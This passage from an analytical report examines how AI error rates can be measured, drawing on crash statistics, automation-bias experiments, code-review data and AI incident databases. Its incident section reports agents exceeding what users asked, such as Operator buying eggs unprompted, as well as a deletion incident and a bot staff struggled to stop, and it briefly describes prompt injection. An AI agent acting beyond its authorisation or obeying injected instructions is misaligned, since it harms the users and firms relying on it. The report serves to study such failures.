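*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates in San Francisco with those of people driving for ride-hailing services. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate, but Cruise's was significantly higher. The Cruise collision is therefore not an example of a fleet that was safer than people overall but still made a mistake a human driver would not make.

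### How a safer fleet can have a new kind of failure

A fleet with a better average could still make such a mistake, because software and people tend to fail for different reasons. Software can avoid many of the ordinary crashes caused by drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But a driver who sees someone fall in front of the car and then feels a bump knows that a person may be underneath. Software has to infer this from sensor data, and it can get it wrong in a situation its developers didn't anticipate.

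Driverless cars also have different kinds of crashes from human drivers. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, as did crashes in which one car turns across another's path. Driverless cars were also more often standing still than human-driven cars when another car hit them from the side or at a junction. A language model coded the crash reports for this study, and its coding matched the official crash type only 74% of the time. These errors are unlikely to explain the single-vehicle result, because correcting the known ones makes the difference larger.

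An average that counts every crash equally can hide a rare fault. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven cars were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A hypothetical fleet could have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer fatal ones, apart from one additional fault that causes a fatal crash every 30 million miles. The fault would add only 0.03 crashes per million miles, so the fleet would still have 67% fewer crashes overall, but its rate of fatal crashes would be more than 80% above the human rate.

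Nothing suggests that Waymo has such a fault, but its crash rate alone can't rule one out. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about one over that distance, so a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo says that even 271 million miles aren't yet enough to draw a statistically sound conclusion about deaths alone.

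### People and AI together

A firm can let software propose an answer and a person make the decision, in the hope that each will correct the other's mistakes.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. That difference is small but statistically significant.

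Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who knew birds could tell when to trust the AI, but those judging reviews, who were barely better than chance, couldn't and sometimes overruled it when it was right.

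This is the broken-leg problem again, and it gets harder as software improves. If the software is right 98% of the time, a reviewer can improve on it only by finding cases where it is at least 25 times as likely to be wrong as usual, compared with 2.5 times if it is right 80% of the time.

Combining people and automated systems looked more promising for creating things such as text or pictures, though only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the system alone also sets a high standard, since a firm may not know in advance which is better. The experiments mostly used older systems, so they are better evidence about how people use advice than about current models.

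### Following wrong advice

Reviewers can also err by overruling too rarely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted breast scans into standard categories of suspicion. Each scan came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

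| | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| Accepting every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The less experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected a fifth of the right ones, so they would have scored higher by accepting everything. Even the very experienced group, which had just five members, gained only about one percentage point by using its own judgement. A wrong category isn't necessarily a missed cancer. A good commercial system would make far fewer errors, though rarer errors may be even harder to notice.

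*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better results. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interviews with managers to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. The spreadsheet would mislead them unless they noticed details in the interviews.

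Consultants without AI got this right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who were also trained to use it. All of them had the interviews and could have found the mistake. The training may have encouraged people to rely on the model more, although we can't tell from the trial why they did worse.

Both experiments used planted mistakes, so they measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often they receive it. The consultants' trial suggests that GPT-4's overall effect on a firm would depend on how many of the firm's tasks resemble the last one. Nobody told the consultants which kind of task they were facing.

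### More code than people can check

The radiologists and consultants at least looked at each case. When AI raises output, people may not have time to do even that.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

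The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

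For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. Multiplying these volumes by the shares above gives a rough ninefold increase in pull requests with no human review, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, so people hadn't become lazier, but they approved most of the additional work without comment.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the human review had caught little, or the automated reviewers were good replacements. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss service failures, untraced defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company had also invested heavily in AI, so other companies may manage the change less well.

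*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in public software projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor suitable weight, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people rather than from AI use in general. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, to below 30%. Their changes were therefore already reviewed less often than other people's before they used the agents.

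Code changes written by AI may also need more review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

More output can cancel out an improvement in the error rate. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to check 20 changes written by people, 10% of which contain a serious mistake. With half an hour for each change, he catches 60% of the mistakes, so an average of 0.8 a week reach customers. AI then doubles the number of changes to 40 and halves the share with a mistake to 5%. If he catches only 20% of the mistakes in the 15 minutes he now has for each change, an average of 1.6 a week reach customers, twice as many as before.

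### What a reviewer needs

Time to check the work helps only if the reviewer can recognise an error, and a plausible but wrong sentence or an omission is much harder to notice than an unusable file.

The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the software. The bird-watchers had their own knowledge, and the opposing lawyer in *Flycatcher* could look up each case, but a doctor correcting a scribe's note has only a memory of the conversation. That evidence helps only if someone consults it. The consultants didn't read the clues they had, and the lawyers never looked up their citations. One remedy is to have reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the software's, at least for a sample of cases, though this uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

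Breast screening shows that a better arrangement is possible. MASAI, a Swedish trial reported by Hernström and colleagues (2025), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the other kind, software scored each scan for risk, one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, with suspicious areas marked. Screening with software required 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% with software and 1.4% without.

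Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate isn't necessarily a benefit. Still, these radiologists had all three things they needed: access to the scan itself, training in reading it without help, and more time for difficult cases, which the software gave them. The radiologists in the automation-bias experiment had the first two and still followed wrong suggestions, but the researchers had made 30% of all the suggestions wrong.

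A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as a factory does when it loosens hoses to test its inspectors. If reviewers catch 18 of 60 planted errors, the firm should expect them to miss about 70% of the software's errors. For the test to work, reviewers can't know which week it takes place.

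## What incident databases and surveys can count

Planted errors can show how often one firm's reviewers miss a mistake. To study failures across many organisations, researchers mostly use incident databases, which are public collections of reported harms from AI, or surveys of companies. Both depend on someone noticing a failure and being willing to report it, and neither counts decisions that went well.

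### How a failure becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a news article or other public document to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its editors decide whether it describes a new incident. For some early entries, contributors searched Google and read promising links from the first three pages of results, according to the database's history page.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't investigate whether the allegation is true. They include deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, as well as mistakes.

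An event counts as near harm if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot just before it injures someone, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count unless somebody relies on it and suffers as a result. These rules are sensible for collecting harmful events, but they leave out most errors.

An incident can also be any size. A single entry could cover Michigan's tens of thousands of reversed fraud findings or Cursor's invented device limit. Editors may list a long campaign and some of its events separately, so one episode can produce several entries.

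The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects cases automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated events. If the models classify articles about the same event differently, the event gets the most common label. The OECD does not check the articles' accuracy.

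The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. If an investigation clears the software a month later, articles about that finding may create a second entry instead of correcting the first.

The third large collection is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. As its name suggests, it is not limited to AI or to incidents.

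### Why the totals differ

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Incident collections also count different things. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) counts source documents, and the AIID has about four of these for every incident. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,705 news articles from three collections that define harm and risk differently. The number of incidents those articles cover is much smaller.

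The AIID and AIAAIC totals below come from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which uses copies of both databases downloaded on 17 June 2026.

| Collection | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Events with alleged harm or near harm | 1,505 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | 2,249 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | About 10 or 30 a day |
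| Popchanovska and colleagues | News articles | 9,705 |

The OECD gives both daily figures on the same page. They would amount to roughly 3,700 or 11,000 cases a year.

The AIID and AIAAIC overlap little. Wang and colleagues compared the entries with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AIID, with six incidents in both. Ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same method can be applied here. AIAAIC included six of the AIID's 16 cases, or 37.5%. If it also included 37.5% of all such cases, there would be about 53 in total, of which the two databases together list 30.

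The estimate assumes that the two collections find cases independently, which is doubtful because both rely heavily on the press and so tend to pick up the same famous cases. That overlap would make 53 too low, while differences in scope and in how editors word titles could make it too high. The estimate covers only failures that became public.

### What 362 incidents in 2025 means

The most widely quoted annual counts come from Stanford University's AI Index, which takes them from the AIID. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count rose by about 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

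Williams and Scurrell call these figures severe underestimates, because firms have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires them to report only very serious events. They also read the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. Underreporting is almost certain, but a rising count doesn't show that errors are becoming more frequent, as with Charlotin's database of court decisions. The count grew 2.4-fold in two years, so if AI use grew by more than that, reported incidents per use fell.

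The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts cases into 14 themes, such as privacy and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while its number of cases rises, if other themes grow faster. The trends are therefore better evidence of what journalists write about than of which systems are becoming safer.

### Workplace incidents and their causes

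Most incidents in the AIID don't concern work. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to screen the 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025. GPT-5 classified 286 of them, or 23%, as having happened at work.

The 23% figure is the closest available to the share of incidents in which software made a decision for a business, but the true share is presumably smaller. The figure includes lawyers who filed invented cases, for example, as well as Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers, which the researchers say dismissed drivers with little human involvement.

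The researchers wanted to know whether these incidents happened because workers had the wrong kind of tool. They asked 202 workers and 197 developers how AI should behave on particular tasks, using 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as "imaginative" or "practical". They then gave GPT-5 the news reports on the 214 incidents that involved tasks from the survey. They used it to assess whether the AI in each incident had shown a trait that workers didn't want, and whether the incident would still have happened if that AI had shown the opposite trait.

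By this test, unwanted traits caused 179 of the 214 incidents (84%). The most common complaint was that a system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Incidents caused by systems that were too fast became less common over time, while those caused by systems that were too imaginative increased after 2022, which fits the spread of language models and their fabrications.

The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that unwanted traits cause incidents, because the question partly assumes that conclusion. Nearly any wrong output can be described as insufficiently precise, and a legal tool that invents a case is by definition not "practical". The study also has no comparison group of systems that never made the news. If workers would have preferred a more precise tool in 84% of those too, we could learn little from the mismatch about which systems fail.

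De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' design choices, although their counts (293 of 378) come to 78%. The developers they surveyed did not necessarily build the systems that failed. The researchers assumed that if the surveyed developers preferred a trait, the developers of the failed system had deliberately given it that trait. But a developer may have wanted a precise system and been unable to build one. Design documents from the companies involved would be much better evidence.

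The researchers compared GPT-5's classifications with those of two people on samples of 100 incidents and revised the instructions until agreement was very high. This shows that the model applied the definitions much as the researchers would have, but not that the definitions identify causes.

### Sixty-two agent failures, or 695

The number of agent failures counted depends mostly on the definition of an agent. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) counted only systems that plan and use tools over several steps, and found 62 failures. Wang and colleagues found 695, because their definition also included companion chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of these, a person was involved each time the system contributed, and in the other 242 the system took the lead.

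Telukunta and colleagues took 35 of their 62 cases from the AIID, 26 from companies' and researchers' own accounts, and one from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A language model screened 363 candidates twice with differently worded instructions, and the first author settled the disagreements. A model from another company agreed less often, and reviewing those disagreements added 13 incidents, about a fifth of the final total. The count is therefore not exact, because it depends considerably on the choice of model.

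They then asked which safeguard could have stopped each failure.

| Earliest safeguard that could have stopped the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| Controls on the individual agent | 52 |
| Controls on how agents interact | 7 |
| Human supervision | 2 |
| Management of the whole group of agents | 1 |

The table understates the role of human supervision because a failure that both better controls and an alert supervisor could have stopped appears only in the top row. When the researchers counted every safeguard involved, human supervision was relevant in 69% of cases, and 82% of cases involved more than one kind of safeguard, as the PocketOS deletion did.

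Many of the 62 were also attacks. The most common descriptions in the largest group include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A firm needs to know about both attacks and mistakes, but the rate of attacks, unlike the rate of mistakes, depends partly on how many people attempt them.

The record that Telukunta and colleagues describe as "accelerating" contains 37 failures from 2025 but only 11 from the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 19 a year. These figures don't show acceleration, though the drop may just reflect delays in reporting.

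### What users could see, stop or undo

Wang and colleagues studied what went wrong between the AI and the people affected. They searched the AIID and AIAAIC by product name, tag and title, removed duplicates and read the sources for 950 candidate cases. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the final 695 cases, with good agreement, and divided the rest.

In 261 cases (38%), the system went beyond what the user thought they had asked for. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In 224 cases (32%), people couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it. In 152 (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected somebody or something else. A case could fall into more than one group.

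The main conclusion is that the harm depends on how a company sets up an agent as well as on the model. An agent that could only report prices would have given the journalist a list of prices instead of buying eggs. In 60 cases, people saw the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those cases involved the more independent systems.

This argument is persuasive for individual cases, but it can't be tested with these counts. The more independent systems are also mostly newer, and journalists may have found their failures more interesting. The researchers say their figures don't show how common each failure is in use.

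They checked how many cases their search had missed, which the other two studies did not report doing. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 entries that the search had passed over, 23 should have been included. At that rate, the search would have missed about 228 cases in total, so the 695 are probably about three-quarters of the eligible cases in the two collections.

Nobody can use these entries to estimate how often each safeguard works, because neither collection systematically records how independently the system was running, whether a person had to approve its actions or whether anyone could undo the result. The entries can also be wrong. For example, one AIAAIC title describes Deloitte Australia as "fined" for its report, when the firm had agreed to repay part of its fee.

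The three studies also share much of their evidence. All use the AIID, and at least two include the same Australian telecoms bot, which sent technicians on unnecessary visits while staff tried to stop it. Their agreement that design matters is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from three independent samples would be.

### The outages of November 2026

Counting is even harder when people disagree about whether AI was involved. In November 2026, Microsoft, US banks and the US Federal Aviation Administration had outages. Some commentators blamed AI agents. The organisations described software, network and patching faults, while officials pointed to a rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

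These explanations would count differently in error rates. If an agent broke a live system, that would be a wrong automated decision. If engineers broke the system while hurrying to repair a flaw that AI had correctly identified, the mistake would be theirs. An ordinary network fault would have nothing to do with AI.

An incident database could still include the rushed repair. The engineers might not have hurried without the AI's discovery, so the outage could pass the AIID's test. Editors might reasonably decide, though, that the AI's role was too small. The outage could also fit the OECD's definition, which covers disruption to critical infrastructure that the use of AI causes "directly or indirectly". Its label would depend on articles from the first few days, when engineers may still be looking for the cause.

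The organisations have the best evidence of what caused their outages, but they also have a reason to avoid embarrassment, as Amazon had when it attributed the Kiro outage to user error. Still, an organisation's use of agents is not evidence that an agent caused its outage. To establish the cause, an investigator would need the log of the last changes to the system, including who or what made each change and who approved it. The November outages don't belong in a count of agent failures until an investigator finds from such logs that an agent was at fault.

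### What surveys of firms measure

Surveys can uncover failures that never reach the press, since an executive may admit to a researcher what the company wouldn't announce. But surveys usually ask whether a firm has had a problem, not how often.

In 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. It reported that 99% of the companies had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% had lost more than $1 million. Those risks included breaking AI regulations and missing sustainability goals, as well as biased outputs, so a company could report a loss even if its software had never given a wrong answer.

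In the same year, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people at organisations of many sizes. Of those whose organisations used AI, 51% reported at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third of respondents reported one caused by inaccuracy. The last figure comes closest to an error rate, but it is a share of respondents rather than a share of decisions that were wrong.

The gap between 99% and 51% probably has more to do with the questions and the companies surveyed than with the software. EY asked only about large companies, which have more chances to suffer a loss, and its list of risks was broad. Both firms ran their own surveys and sell advice on using AI, so they benefit if clients worry about it. That is a reason to read the exact questions before quoting the results, though it doesn't make the answers false.

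Even a perfectly worded survey would not give an error rate. If a firm makes n independent decisions and each has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that it makes at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A large firm that makes a million automated decisions a year with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 is almost certain to have at least one error. A small firm that makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of having one. In a survey of whether firms had any errors, large firms would look worse, although their software's error rate is one tenth as high.

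Firms also can't report errors they don't know about. A company that checks its software carefully will find more mistakes than one that never checks, so it may appear less reliable.

### Records that would supply a denominator

Driving is the field where the necessary records already exist. Waymo's published mileage is the denominator for its crash reports and insurance claims.

For most other automated decisions, the best source would be deployment logs, which record each decision, the software version and any later correction. Many firms could produce them, but Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, monitored their AI for accuracy, drift and misuse. They also cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

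Insurance claims data would be useful because an insurer knows how many customers it covers and how much it has paid out. To calculate an error rate, the insurer would also need to know how many decisions each customer's software had made. Claims data leave out losses that are too small to be worth claiming or that the policy excludes, and a patient who wrongly loses care may never file a claim. None of the three incident studies used insurance data.

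Mandatory reports can reveal failures that firms would prefer to hide, but in late 2026 they cover only a small part of the problem. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. A wrong refund policy or an invented reference is far below that threshold. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed its requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

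The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing incidents consistently across countries. Common criteria would make it easier to combine national totals, but to calculate incident rates, regulators would still need to know how often people used each system.

A firm with complete logs can estimate its own error rate without relying on incident databases or surveys. It could draw 500 decisions at random and have someone independent check them. If 10 were wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, with a margin of error of a little over one percentage point either way. Measuring the rate of rare disasters would require many firms to pool their logs.
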